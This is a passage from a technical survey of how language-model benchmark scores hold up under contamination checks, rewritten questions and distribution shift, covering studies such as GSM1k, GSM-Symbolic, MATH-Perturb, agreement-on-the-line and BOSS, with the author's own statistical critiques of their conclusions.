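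The models ranked in mostly the same order on the new test, GSM1k, as on the original, GSM8K, but some exceptions would matter when choosing a model. Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics, ranked 12th of 63 on GSM8K with 82.6% and 20th on GSM1k with 75.4%. Claude 3 Opus scored 2.4 points lower than Math-Shepherd on GSM8K but 7.0 points higher on GSM1k.

I would be more cautious about the gap of any single model, because the prompt can change it a lot. 

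DeepSeek-Math 7B solved 18.7% of GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0% with the other, probably because of the answer format. Its result changed from a gain of 3.1 points with the first prompt to a loss of 6.4 with the second. Math-Shepherd's drop was nearly the same with both prompts, at 7.2 and 7.4 points.

To test whether memorisation explains the gaps, the team measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K test set word for word. Models with a higher likelihood per character tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would be a stronger link.) There were exceptions. Math-Shepherd had a large gap but a fairly low likelihood of generating the test set. The Llemma models had a high likelihood and almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Contamination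 therefore doesn't always raise a score. Scores can also be too high for other reasons, since developers may have trained on very similar problems, for instance, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

### Changed names, numbers and methods

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones and keeps more of each question the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates whose names and numbers a program can change. They generated 50 versions of each, making 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

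For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the model's 50 scores on the new versions. Changing only the names had little effect, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would slightly easier numbers in the original questions, since all the models answered the same 100 questions. The team kept the new numbers in a similar range to limit this problem. The results also don't always agree with GSM1k. Llama 3 8B's score barely dropped here, but its base version lost 5.4 points on GSM1k with the standard prompt.

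Mirzadeh and colleagues put more weight on how much the scores varied between sets. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15, which they take as a sign of fragile reasoning. But chance could account for most of this spread, because each set has only 100 questions. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of 4 points between sets, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart.

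A harder variant adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Every model tested did much worse on such questions, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%. These questions differ in type from the originals, so the drop is not evidence of contamination.

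The largest gaps come from a stricter way of scoring. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, as programs that generate new versions. They tested 13 models, giving credit for a problem only if a model solved the original and all three new versions, and reported that accuracy fell by 58% to 80% of its original value. A model that has memorised nothing and has a 70% chance of solving any version of any problem would score 70% on the original test and $0.7^4 = 24\%$ under the strict rule, a fall of 66%. The reported gaps therefore reflect both memorisation and ordinary inconsistency, and they can't go on the same plot as GSM1k's drops.

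Errors in MATH's answer key provide better evidence of memorisation. One problem is to find all solutions of $\sqrt{3x+6} = x+2$, which are −2 and 1, but the key lists only 1. Srivastava and colleagues found that some models' answers matched flawed keys like this one, and that the matches disappeared on corrected versions.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made it easier to separate memorisation from difficulty. Their 12 annotators took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and made two small edits to each. The simple edit leaves the method of solution unchanged, while the hard edit makes the old method fail. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. Developers often train on the former, so a memorisation effect should be larger there. Averaged over the 18 models, the accuracies were:

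| Origin of the problem | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH training set | 55.9% | 51.7% | 34.9% |
| MATH test set | 51.2% | 51.1% | 33.0% |

The simple edit lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on problems from the training set and by almost nothing on problems from the test set. Much of the training-set drop comes from one model, MetaMath-13B, which fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on those problems while rising from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test problems. Without that model, the drop is still 3.0 points. Huang and colleagues regard the small drops as progress since the functional MATH study, but they scored each edited problem separately, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

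Over all 279 problems, a line fitted to the 18 models' accuracies on the original problems and after the simple edit has a slope of 1.00 and an $R^2$ of 0.97. The hard edit lowers accuracy by 19.9 points on average, but $R^2$ is still 0.94 for raw accuracies and 0.96 on logit axes. o1-mini ranks first on the original problems and after both edits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on the original problems (58.8% against 57.0%) but behind it after the hard edit (27.2% against 34.4%).

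Raw drops in accuracy are again misleading when the starting accuracy is near 100%. On the hard edit, o1-mini lost 15.8 percentage points and GPT-4o lost 27.6, but o1-mini's loss was larger on the logit scale, at 1.5 compared with 1.1.

Hard edits produce harder problems, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. To estimate how much came from misapplied methods, the team read 20 wrong answers from each model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. These percentages are rough because the samples are small. In one problem, three of ten people around a table give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that consecutive presenters sit side by side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ignored the order and gave 1/12, the answer to the original problem, instead of 1/36.

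### Whether contamination changes the order of models

Contamination would matter less for choosing a model if it raised all scores by similar amounts. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this on 47 public models and 3,691 questions from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Each question had an original wording and a paraphrase. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The rank correlation with scores on a separate set of newly generated questions was 0.972.

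A result like this could also mean that the method is too weak to detect contamination. Xiao and Cheng tested this possibility on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. In the main leak condition, these models scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after a correction for the paraphrases' difficulty. Control models trained only on the legitimate training set showed no such gap. With the contaminated models added to the GSM8K leaderboard, one fell 17 places and another fell 10 when the questions were paraphrased. The method fails for models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but a comparison with the newly generated questions detected those models.

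The correction for difficulty matters a lot on HellaSwag. Even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on its paraphrases, because rewording made the wrong endings harder to rule out. Without the correction, every model would appear contaminated.

Among the public models, Xiao and Cheng found only 3 clear cases of unequal contamination in 188 model-benchmark pairs. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, with a 16.4-point advantage on the original wording relative to the typical model. In a simulation, the rank correlation did not fall below 0.97 until half of the models had an advantage of about 16 points on half of the questions.

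This fits the GSM1k results better than it might seem. A scatter of 2.5 points is small when scores run from 1% to 93%, so a few models can have inflated scores without much effect on the overall ranking. But a correlation over such a wide range is weak evidence that the higher-scoring of two close models is better. Although the analysis is recent, most of the 47 models date from 2023 and 2024. The method also cannot detect contamination that is equal across all models.

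There is some evidence that older tests are more affected by rewording. *SPENCE* (2026) tests models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks that require turning a question into a database query. On the three older benchmarks, every model became less accurate as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording, with rank correlations mostly between −0.6 and −0.95. There was little sign of this on BIRD, the newest. Contamination is a plausible explanation, though the benchmarks may differ in other ways. The rank correlations also don't measure how many points of accuracy the models lost.

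### Questions newer than the model

Another way to avoid contamination is to use questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) describes a small example. The researchers first gave two models a school mathematics exam that might have been in their training data, which ended in October 2023. They then repeated the test with the 2024 exam, which appeared online that May.

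The difficulty is that one year's exam may be harder than another's, so a drop on the new paper proves little. Comparing models released before and after the exam helps, because only the later ones could have trained on it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest with new problems every year. They fitted a line on logit axes that predicts a model's AIME 2025 score from its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and added a term for models released after the contest:

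$$\text{logit}(\text{AIME}) = \alpha + \beta \, \text{logit}(\text{MATH-500}) + \gamma \, [\text{released after AIME 2025}]$$

If later models had memorised the contest problems, $\gamma$ should be positive, because their AIME scores would be higher than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This result does not rule out a modest effect, or contamination of MATH-500, which was public before any of the models came out.

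The same design suits programming. Contest sites date their new coding problems, and SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real bugs in open-source software, could draw on bug reports newer than the models. A fair comparison would again need to separate contamination from changes in difficulty, for example by scoring older models on the same new problems.

### When scores approach 100%

Reproducing a test is much less useful once models can solve nearly all of it. The GSM1k data show part of the problem; $R^2$ is 0.99 over all 63 models but 0.88 over the 28 that scored above 70% on GSM8K. The scatter around the line is about the same in both groups, but the strong models cover a narrower range of scores, so the scatter is a larger share of their variation.

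Near 100%, models' accuracies can differ very little. Suppose that several models have true accuracies between 96% and 98% on a test of 1,000 questions. The 95% confidence interval on each score is about one point either way, which is half of that range, so the slope of a line fitted to these models would be mostly noise. Probit axes don't solve this, because they stretch the sampling error along with the differences between models. A few errors in the answer key can also change which model ranks first.

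Models can quickly approach the maximum score on a test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate that the highest score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data, which run to March 2026.

Stricter scoring can bring back some of the differences. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four, each with one seed question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over four tries and across a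 whole family.

The fall could happen even if the variations were no harder than the seed questions. A model that made random mistakes 3% of the time would get all 16 answers right (four tries at four prompts) for only 61% of families. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes probably cluster in a few families. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

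Consistency scores separate the top models more clearly than single-try scores do. The top five were within 2 points of each other on single tries but spanned 12 points on consistency, from 80.5% to 92.4%. The spread also nearly doubles on the probit scale, from 0.30 to 0.57, so the ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain all of the increase. Plotting many models' consistency scores on an original test against those on a renewed one might show whether the linear trend continues among models whose single-try scores are almost identical.

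The choice of questions could distort such a plot, however. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four tries. Questions picked this way are unusually hard for the models used to pick them, which could put those models below the line even if they are no less robust than the others. The selection of images for ImageNet-A caused a similar problem.

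## Surveys of many question-answering models

Fine-tuning gives a language model a known in-distribution source, even when its developer has not disclosed the pretraining data. Researchers can fine-tune many models on SQuAD, score them on other question-answering datasets, and look for kinds of model that depart from the linear trend. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated more than 350 models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. Most of the fine-tuned models followed one trend, and models prompted without fine-tuning were above it.

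### One reference dataset and 15 others

The ID score in this survey is a model's F1 on the SQuAD development set. The OOD score is its average F1 on 15 other datasets, the four test sets Miller and colleagues built in 2020 and 11 from the MRQA shared task. Their passages include CNN articles, film plots, medical articles, school science textbooks and English exams from China. Awadalla and colleagues plotted both scores on logit axes, fitted a baseline to the fully fine-tuned models, and measured effective robustness against it.

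Researchers usually fine-tune a model for SQuAD by adding a small output layer, called a span head, that picks the first and last words of the answer in the passage, and then updating all the weights. The survey compared three architectures fine-tuned this way: encoders such as BERT, which read the whole text at once; decoders such as GPT-2, which process it from left to right; and encoder-decoders such as BART, which combine the two. All three followed the same trend. Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, effective robustness also did not depend strongly on model size.

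Parameter-efficient methods, which freeze most of a model's weights and train only a small number, made no noticeable difference to the trend. This is a little surprising because earlier work had suggested that freezing weights might preserve robustness. The result may not hold for every choice of weights, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slope changed with the layers they updated. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, also left models on the ordinary trend. Both disturb a model's inputs slightly during training, which probably doesn't prepare it well for a different kind of text.

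The model families learned from different pretraining corpora, which weakens the comparison of architectures and is hard to avoid in a survey of existing models. If one architecture were more robust but had a worse corpus, the two effects could cancel out. Comparing sizes within BERT and within GPT-2 largely avoids this problem. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to matter much, since six fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa Large had nearly the same effective robustness.

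### Models that answer from a prompt

In zero-shot use, a model sees only the passage and the question. For in-context learning, Awadalla and colleagues added one or four solved SQuAD examples to the prompt. Zero-shot and in-context models were both well above the trend for fine-tuned models. The best in-context model scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD than the best fine-tuned model but did about equally well on the other datasets.

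Part of this advantage may come from the choice of reference dataset. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD learns its conventions, such as how long an answer usually is, which raises its SQuAD score more than its other scores. This moves the model to the right on the plot, much as contamination does. A zero-shot model has not been fine-tuned on SQuAD, so SQuAD is not really in-distribution for it. Its scores on SQuAD and on other datasets should therefore be closer together, even if it is no better at handling unfamiliar text.

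The survey also covers models trained on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, which fall between prompting and full fine-tuning. Models with a new span head stayed close to the trend for fully fine-tuned models. Models that kept their existing output layer and learned to generate the answer were more robust, especially GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B. Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 1,024 improved these GPT models' SQuAD scores but reduced their effective robustness.

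A model's effective robustness can fall even as its OOD accuracy rises, because the baseline rises with ID accuracy. The line from the first worked example, with a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5 on probit axes, predicts 63% OOD accuracy at 80% ID accuracy and 78% at 90%. If a model goes from 80% ID and 70% OOD accuracy to 90% and 80%, it gains 10 points on both, but its effective robustness drops from about 7 points to 2. More fine-tuning can therefore be a good idea even when it moves a model closer to the line.

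It is also unclear whether the two GPT models stood out because of their size or their architecture. Both have more than a billion parameters and are larger than all the other models in the few-example comparison.

### Three datasets that depart from the average

Most of the 15 datasets showed roughly the same pattern as the average, but three did not. On the new Wikipedia test set, all models were close to the diagonal, where ID and OOD scores are equal. This fits the small losses Miller and colleagues measured on it. Because hardly any models lost points, one kind of model could not be much more robust than another.

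SearchQA pairs questions from the quiz show Jeopardy! with passages from Google search results. The trend for fine-tuned models was flatter here, so an improvement on SQuAD came with a smaller improvement on SearchQA. Among zero-shot and in-context models, only the larger ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B, still did better than the trend. This may be partly because Awadalla and colleagues cut each test passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for in-context learning, which could remove the answer from a long passage. If so, the survey underestimates the accuracy of in-context models on datasets with long texts.

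DROP's questions about Wikipedia passages often require arithmetic or counting. Gains on SQuAD brought only small gains on DROP until a model reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD, and much larger ones after that. This bend in the trend appears on logit axes, so the ceiling on scores doesn't explain it. But it shows up when models given few examples are compared with fully fine-tuned ones, so it could reflect a difference between these two groups instead of a threshold that every model crosses. Either way, extrapolating from the weaker models would badly underestimate the stronger models' DROP scores.

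An average over 15 datasets can look straight even when the trends for some of them are flat or curved. The plot for the most similar dataset is therefore a better guide than the average for predicting performance on a particular kind of text. Sampling error varies between these plots because the test sets differ in size. RACE, the set of English exams, has only 674 questions, so sampling error alone could move a model's score by almost 4 points either way. For SearchQA, which has 16,980 questions, it could move the score by less than 1 point.

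### Whether benchmarks rank methods alike

A plot of models trained on SQuAD can't show whether a method that works better on SQuAD would also work better on another benchmark if trained there. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, using 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 and 32 benchmarks. They trained every method from its usual starting point on every benchmark, with six choices of training settings, for a total of 3,840 runs. They scored each model on the same benchmark it was trained on, so all the scores are ID and can't show whether a trained model copes with a shift.

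Two benchmarks have high concurrence if they rank the methods similarly. Formally, if $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the exact-match scores of a method trained and tested on benchmarks $B_1$ and $B_2$, then

$$\text{concurrence}(B_1, B_2) = \text{corr}(P_1, P_2)$$

where the correlation is taken over the methods. Liu and colleagues mainly used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of methods that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Twenty methods make 190 pairs. A $\tau$ of 0.8, their rough threshold for high concurrence, means that 171 pairs have the same order and 19 don't, if there are no ties.

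Among six benchmarks with questions written by people, 10 of the 15 pairs had a concurrence above 0.8. SQuAD's concurrence was 0.92 with HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and 0.84 with NaturalQuestions, which uses real Google searches. Its lowest was 0.77, with DROP. SQuAD and NewsQA had a concurrence of 0.87 even though their workers wrote questions under different conditions. SQuAD's workers could see the passage, which encourages them to reuse its wording, while NewsQA's workers saw only a bullet-point summary of the article.

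Years of work on SQuAD don't seem to have produced many methods that help only on SQuAD. One likely case is DocumentReader, a 2017 system that did poorly on a fill-in-the-blank benchmark made from CNN articles. Liu and colleagues suspect that parts of its text preparation were specific to SQuAD.

The exceptions show that concurrence depends heavily on how a benchmark is built and which methods are compared. ReCoRD excludes every question that a strong 2018 model answered correctly. Its concurrence with SQuAD was low for methods weaker than that model and high for stronger ones. A similar filter caused a similar bend in the trend on ImageNet-A. On bAbI, a set of simple computer-generated stories, methods scored either near 100% or near chance, so it was hard to tell from their scores which was better.

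Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark from passages of random words, in which the question is a garbled copy of the words around the answer. It ranked methods without pretraining much as SQuAD does, because matching similar words is useful on both. But pretraining helped a lot on SQuAD and not at all on the random words. Whether the two benchmarks rank methods similarly therefore depends on which methods are compared.

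More recent work suggests that unequal practice can make language models rank differently from one benchmark to another. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, and found that they differed when the models answered directly. The rankings became more alike after each model had practised the task through reinforcement learning, without a labelled training set. On another pair of benchmarks, the rankings were similar before this practice and remained so afterwards. Some of the scatter on plots of current models may therefore come from differences in the kinds of task each developer trained on.

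### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy requires correct answers to the new questions, which can be expensive to collect. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without them. For pairs of models, they measured the agreement rate, which is the share of examples on which both models give the same answer. When OOD accuracy was linearly related to ID accuracy on probit axes, OOD agreement was also linearly related to ID agreement, with almost the same slope and offset as the accuracy line, a pattern they call agreement-on-the-line.

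The simplest version of their method works as follows:

1. Run several models on the ID test set and on the new, unlabelled examples.
2. For every pair of models, compute the agreement rate on both sets.
3. Fit a line through these pairs of agreement rates on probit axes.
4. Use the slope and offset of this line to convert each model's ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 80% of ID examples and 63% of OOD examples, and another pair on 90% and 78%. On probit axes, the line through these points has a slope of 1 and an offset of about −0.5. By the same line, a model with 95% ID accuracy should have an OOD accuracy of about 87%. A more elaborate version also uses the model's own OOD agreement rates and is usually somewhat more accurate.

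The next table gives results for five image shifts, with the error of the more elaborate version in the last column:

| Shift | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Mean error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 |
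| Camelyon17 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| iWildCam | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 5.0 |

On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so users can check it for a sign that the method may not work. This check isn't completely reliable, because agreement on CIFAR-10.2 was almost perfectly linear, but its slope differed from the slope for accuracy and the estimates were off by almost 4 points.

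There is no obvious reason for the two lines to match, since models can agree on wrong answers. Baek and colleagues found that the slopes differed for most kinds of classifier other than neural networks, including nearest-neighbour methods and random forests. The method therefore depends on a pattern that seems mostly specific to neural networks, and nobody has proved when it must hold.

Estimating out-of-distribution performance from agreement did work for question answering. Baek and colleagues tested 99 of the SQuAD leaderboard models on the Amazon reviews. They measured agreement between two models as the F1 of one model's answers, with the other's answers as the reference. Agreement had an $R^2$ of 0.94, and the estimates were off by an average of 2.8 F1 points, which is small compared with the average of 17.4 points that leaderboard models lost on the same reviews.

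A more direct approach is to use the agreement rate itself as the estimate of OOD accuracy. On the satellite images, this estimate was off by 9.0 points on average. The agreement rate can still be useful for ranking models. *ODP-Bench* reports rank correlations with true performance of 0.979 on a set of cell images and 0.926 on artistic versions of ImageNet classes. The original argument for the approach assumed that models' confidence matches their accuracy. This assumption failed on both sets, and more severely on the cell images, where the rank correlation was higher.

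### Fine-tuned copies of one language model

Agreement is informative only if the models make different mistakes. The leaderboard models came from many research groups, but a user may want to fine-tune several copies of a single language model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* tested three ways of making such copies differ: starting each copy's span head from different random values, changing the order of the training data, or training each copy on a different 10% of the data.

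Random span heads worked best. With the other two methods, the copies tended to agree nearly as often on new text as on SQuAD. This pulled the agreement line towards the diagonal, which makes OOD performance look better than it is. The table shows the mean error of the estimated F1 as a percentage of the true F1:

| Model and test set | Random span heads | Different data order | Different 10% subsets |
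|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, Reddit | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Amazon | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| OPT-125M, Reddit | 5.4 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| OPT-125M, Amazon | 6.5 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| BERT, Reddit | 8.6 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| BERT, Amazon | 14.7 | 16.6 | 22.1 |

An error of 6.3% is about 4.4 points for a model with a true F1 of 70. The paper concludes that only random heads reliably make the two lines match. That seems fair for GPT-2 and OPT, but for BERT, random heads were barely better than a different data order, and neither gave good estimates on Amazon.

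The method used to create variety mattered less when GPT-2 generated its answers freely, without a span head. The paper reports that all three methods produced matching lines in that setting, perhaps because a model that can write any answer can make more kinds of mistakes. But the estimates for Amazon were off by 12% to 16%, so I would not rely on them for anything precise.

Combining different base models worked better. Versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama fine-tuned on SQuAD all fell on one accuracy line, with a matching line for agreement. The agreement method's estimates were off by 3.6% on Reddit, 3.6% on Amazon and 1.6% on the New York Times. The best confidence-based method was off by 9.2%, 7.3% and 2.8%, although it predicted exact match instead of F1. On the new Wikipedia set, a different confidence-based method was slightly better than the agreement method, with an error of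 5.2% against 6.3%.

The single accuracy line also partly addresses the weakness in Awadalla and colleagues' comparison of architectures. Image models pretrained on different data can follow separate lines, but these language models followed one line despite their different corpora. The corpora may have been too similar to produce separate lines, since they all consisted largely of English web text and books. The largest models tested had 7 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to current models with much more varied training.

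### Models without fine-tuning

The evidence is weaker for models that have not been fine-tuned on the task, although most people now use language models this way. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* includes a test of saved versions of OLMo 7B from different points in its pretraining. Between SQuAD and Reddit, $R^2$ was 0.91 for F1 and 0.89 for agreement. These values are similar to those for the leaderboard models on Reddit, but below the paper's 0.95 threshold for relying on an estimate. All the points also came from one model's pretraining run, which should make the line tighter.

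Other signals that need no labels have had mixed success. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well language models predict outcomes from tabular data without task-specific training, and whether it is possible to tell in advance which tasks a given model will do well on. The most useful signal was how widely the model's predicted probabilities varied between cases, though there were clear outliers. For smaller models, most signals had little relation to performance.

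For a prompted model, writing correct answers for a sample of the new questions is probably safer. With 400 labelled questions and an accuracy near 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 points either way. That is roughly as precise as the agreement method when that method works well, and it doesn't require the model to follow a linear trend.

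## Fine-tuning experiments that compare the shape of the trend across text tasks

Most of the evidence on text so far comes from question answering, where the scores of fine-tuned models usually follow a rising line. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the same procedure to five tasks and reported three shapes: a straight line, a line with a bend, and a V. These shapes are uncertain, because a bend can come from the choice of axes and a V can appear among models that do little better than guessing.

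### Five tasks with three shifts each

Yuan and colleagues named their benchmark BOSS. For each task, it has one ID dataset for fine-tuning and three OOD datasets. The numbers in the table are scores of a fully fine-tuned model (accuracy for the first three tasks, F1 for the other two):

| Task | ID dataset | OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon reviews, 90.9 | DynaSent, 47.4; SemEval, 49.9; SST, 75.2 |
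| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments, 87.2 | AdvCivil, 57.5; Implicit Hate, 63.8; ToxiGen, 68.8 |
| Natural language inference | MNLI, 89.4 | ANLI, 36.2; ContractNLI, 37.1; WANLI, 63.3 |
| Named entity recognition | Few-NERD, 79.9 | CoNLL, 69.1; E-NER, 48.0; WNUT, 45.5 |
| Extractive question answering | SQuAD, 93.1 | AdvQA, 51.2; NewsQA, 63.8; SearchQA, 37.5 |

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In named entity recognition, a model marks names in a text, such as those of people, places and organisations.

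Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult shifts. They looked for OOD datasets from a different source than the ID data, preferably with dissimilar text, and dropped those on which a fine-tuned model still did well. They excluded the four SQuAD test sets from 2020 because a T5 model trained on SQuAD scored 89.0 F1 on them. BOSS therefore omits some shifts for which other researchers had found a close linear trend, and its results can't establish how common bent and V-shaped trends are in text generally.

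To get models with a range of ID scores, the team varied four things:

- the size of the model, using small, base and large versions of two language models, T5 and DeBERTa;
- the length of training, with a measurement at every tenth of the first pass through the data and after each later pass;
- the number of training examples, with five runs for each number;
- the number of parameters that training could change.

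The BOSS scores start close to 0, so they cover a much wider range than those on the SQuAD leaderboard, where the weakest model had 54.7 F1. Many of the low scores probably belong to models that had barely begun training, which people wouldn't normally submit to a leaderboard. The team also removed outlying points by hand to make the fitted lines clearer, so the plots show less scatter than the full data.

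### The three shapes and their proposed causes

Yuan and colleagues classify the trend as linear for sentiment analysis, entity recognition and two of the three toxicity shifts. In these cases, OOD scores rose with ID scores, but usually more slowly, so the gap between the two grew as models improved. Among the entity recognition datasets, CoNLL's news text had the line closest to the diagonal, and WNUT's social media posts had the line furthest from it.

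Sentiment analysis fits the linear category loosely. The T5-small results follow a shallow line that starts at an ID accuracy of about 60%, while the results for the two larger T5 models follow a steeper line that starts at about 85%. Yuan and colleagues still count the trend as linear because both lines rise.

In question answering, OOD scores grew slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. The change was sharpest for SearchQA and mildest for NewsQA. The proposed explanation is that models first learn shortcuts that help on SQuAD but barely help on the other datasets, and pick up more general knowledge of the task later.

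On all three NLI shifts, OOD accuracy followed a V shape, first falling and then recovering as MNLI accuracy rose. Yuan and colleagues compare this with earlier results on very large language models, where medium-sized models did worse than small ones on some tasks and the largest did best. The proposed explanation is that a dataset contains a distractor task alongside the true one. In NLI, the distractor could be checking how many words the premise and hypothesis share. A medium-sized model may be just good enough to learn the distractor, while a stronger model can ignore it.

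The exception was the shift from Civil Comments to AdvCivil, where OOD scores fell along two separate lines as ID scores rose. AdvCivil contains comments that the team altered with typos and distracting sentences. The team suggests that models with higher ID scores relied more on shortcuts that these changes removed.

### Bends that a probit line would produce

BOSS uses plain axes, so some of its bends may come from the scale. Yuan and colleagues did not check this, and the calculations below are not from their paper. Take a probit line with a slope of 1 and an offset of −1.2:

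| ID score | OOD score | OOD points gained per ID point since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | |
| 60% | 17% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 36% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 53% | 1.7 |

On plain axes, two straight segments that meet somewhere between 60% and 80% would fit these numbers fairly well. On probit axes the trend does not change there, so the apparent turning point is not good evidence that models start learning something new.

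The same calculation gives a prediction for the three question-answering shifts. Suppose that each one follows a probit line with a slope of 1 that passes through the fully fine-tuned model's scores. The lower a line ends, the sharper its bend should look on plain axes. The last column compares the average growth above an ID score of 80 with the growth between 30 and 60:

| Test set | OOD F1 at 93.1 on SQuAD | Predicted at 80 | Predicted at 60 | Predicted at 30 | Late growth divided by early growth |
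|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 63.8 | 38.5 | 18.9 | 4.9 | 4 |
| AdvQA | 51.2 | 26.9 | 11.5 | 2.4 | 6 |
| SearchQA | 37.5 | 16.8 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 9 |

The predicted order matches what Yuan and colleagues observed, with the sharpest bend for SearchQA and the mildest for NewsQA. This order can be explained without a change in what models learn. The match is rough, because the lowest NewsQA scores in the plot are around 10 F1, higher than this line predicts for weak models. The real slope may be below 1, or the relation may not be exactly a probit line.

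Awadalla and colleagues provide a more direct check, because they plotted the same shifts to NewsQA and SearchQA on logit axes and reported no bend for either. They did find a bend on DROP, so rescaling doesn't remove every bend.

Rescaling the axes can also bend a straight line. Suppose WNUT scores rise in a straight line on plain axes, from 0 at an ID score of 0 to 45.5 at an ID score of 79.9. On probit axes, the slope would be about 0.78 between ID scores of 20 and 40 but 0.58 above 40. Over a range this wide, a trend well below the diagonal usually can't be straight on both kinds of axes. The difference between the linear and piecewise linear types in BOSS therefore partly reflects where the scores lie, and I would not treat it as evidence that models learn the two kinds of task differently.

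### V shapes close to chance

A V-shaped trend is harder to dismiss as an artifact of scaling, because no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can turn it into a rising line. If one model scores higher than another on MNLI and lower on ANLI, it will still do so after any such rescaling.

The ANLI plot is hard to interpret because the scores vary so little. They range from about 28% to 38%, and guessing among three labels gives about 33%. With 3,200 test questions, the 95% confidence interval on each score is about ±1.6 points, so sampling error alone can't explain a dip to 28%. But even a model at 38% can hardly do the task, so the plot mostly shows how models with almost no skill on ANLI differ from one another.

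How ANLI was collected may explain the dip. People wrote its examples in rounds, trying to find ones that the NLI models of the time would get wrong. A model that learns roughly what those models had learned should repeat their mistakes and score below chance, while accuracy should rise again for better models. Selecting the images for ImageNet-A had a similar effect.

Some evidence suggests that ANLI accuracy recovers among better models. A version of T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 90.6% on MNLI and 46.0% on ANLI, compared with 89.4% and 36.2% for the smaller model in the first table. That is a gain of 1.2 points on MNLI and 9.8 on ANLI. The right-hand side of the V therefore seems to be real, though two models are not enough to estimate its slope.

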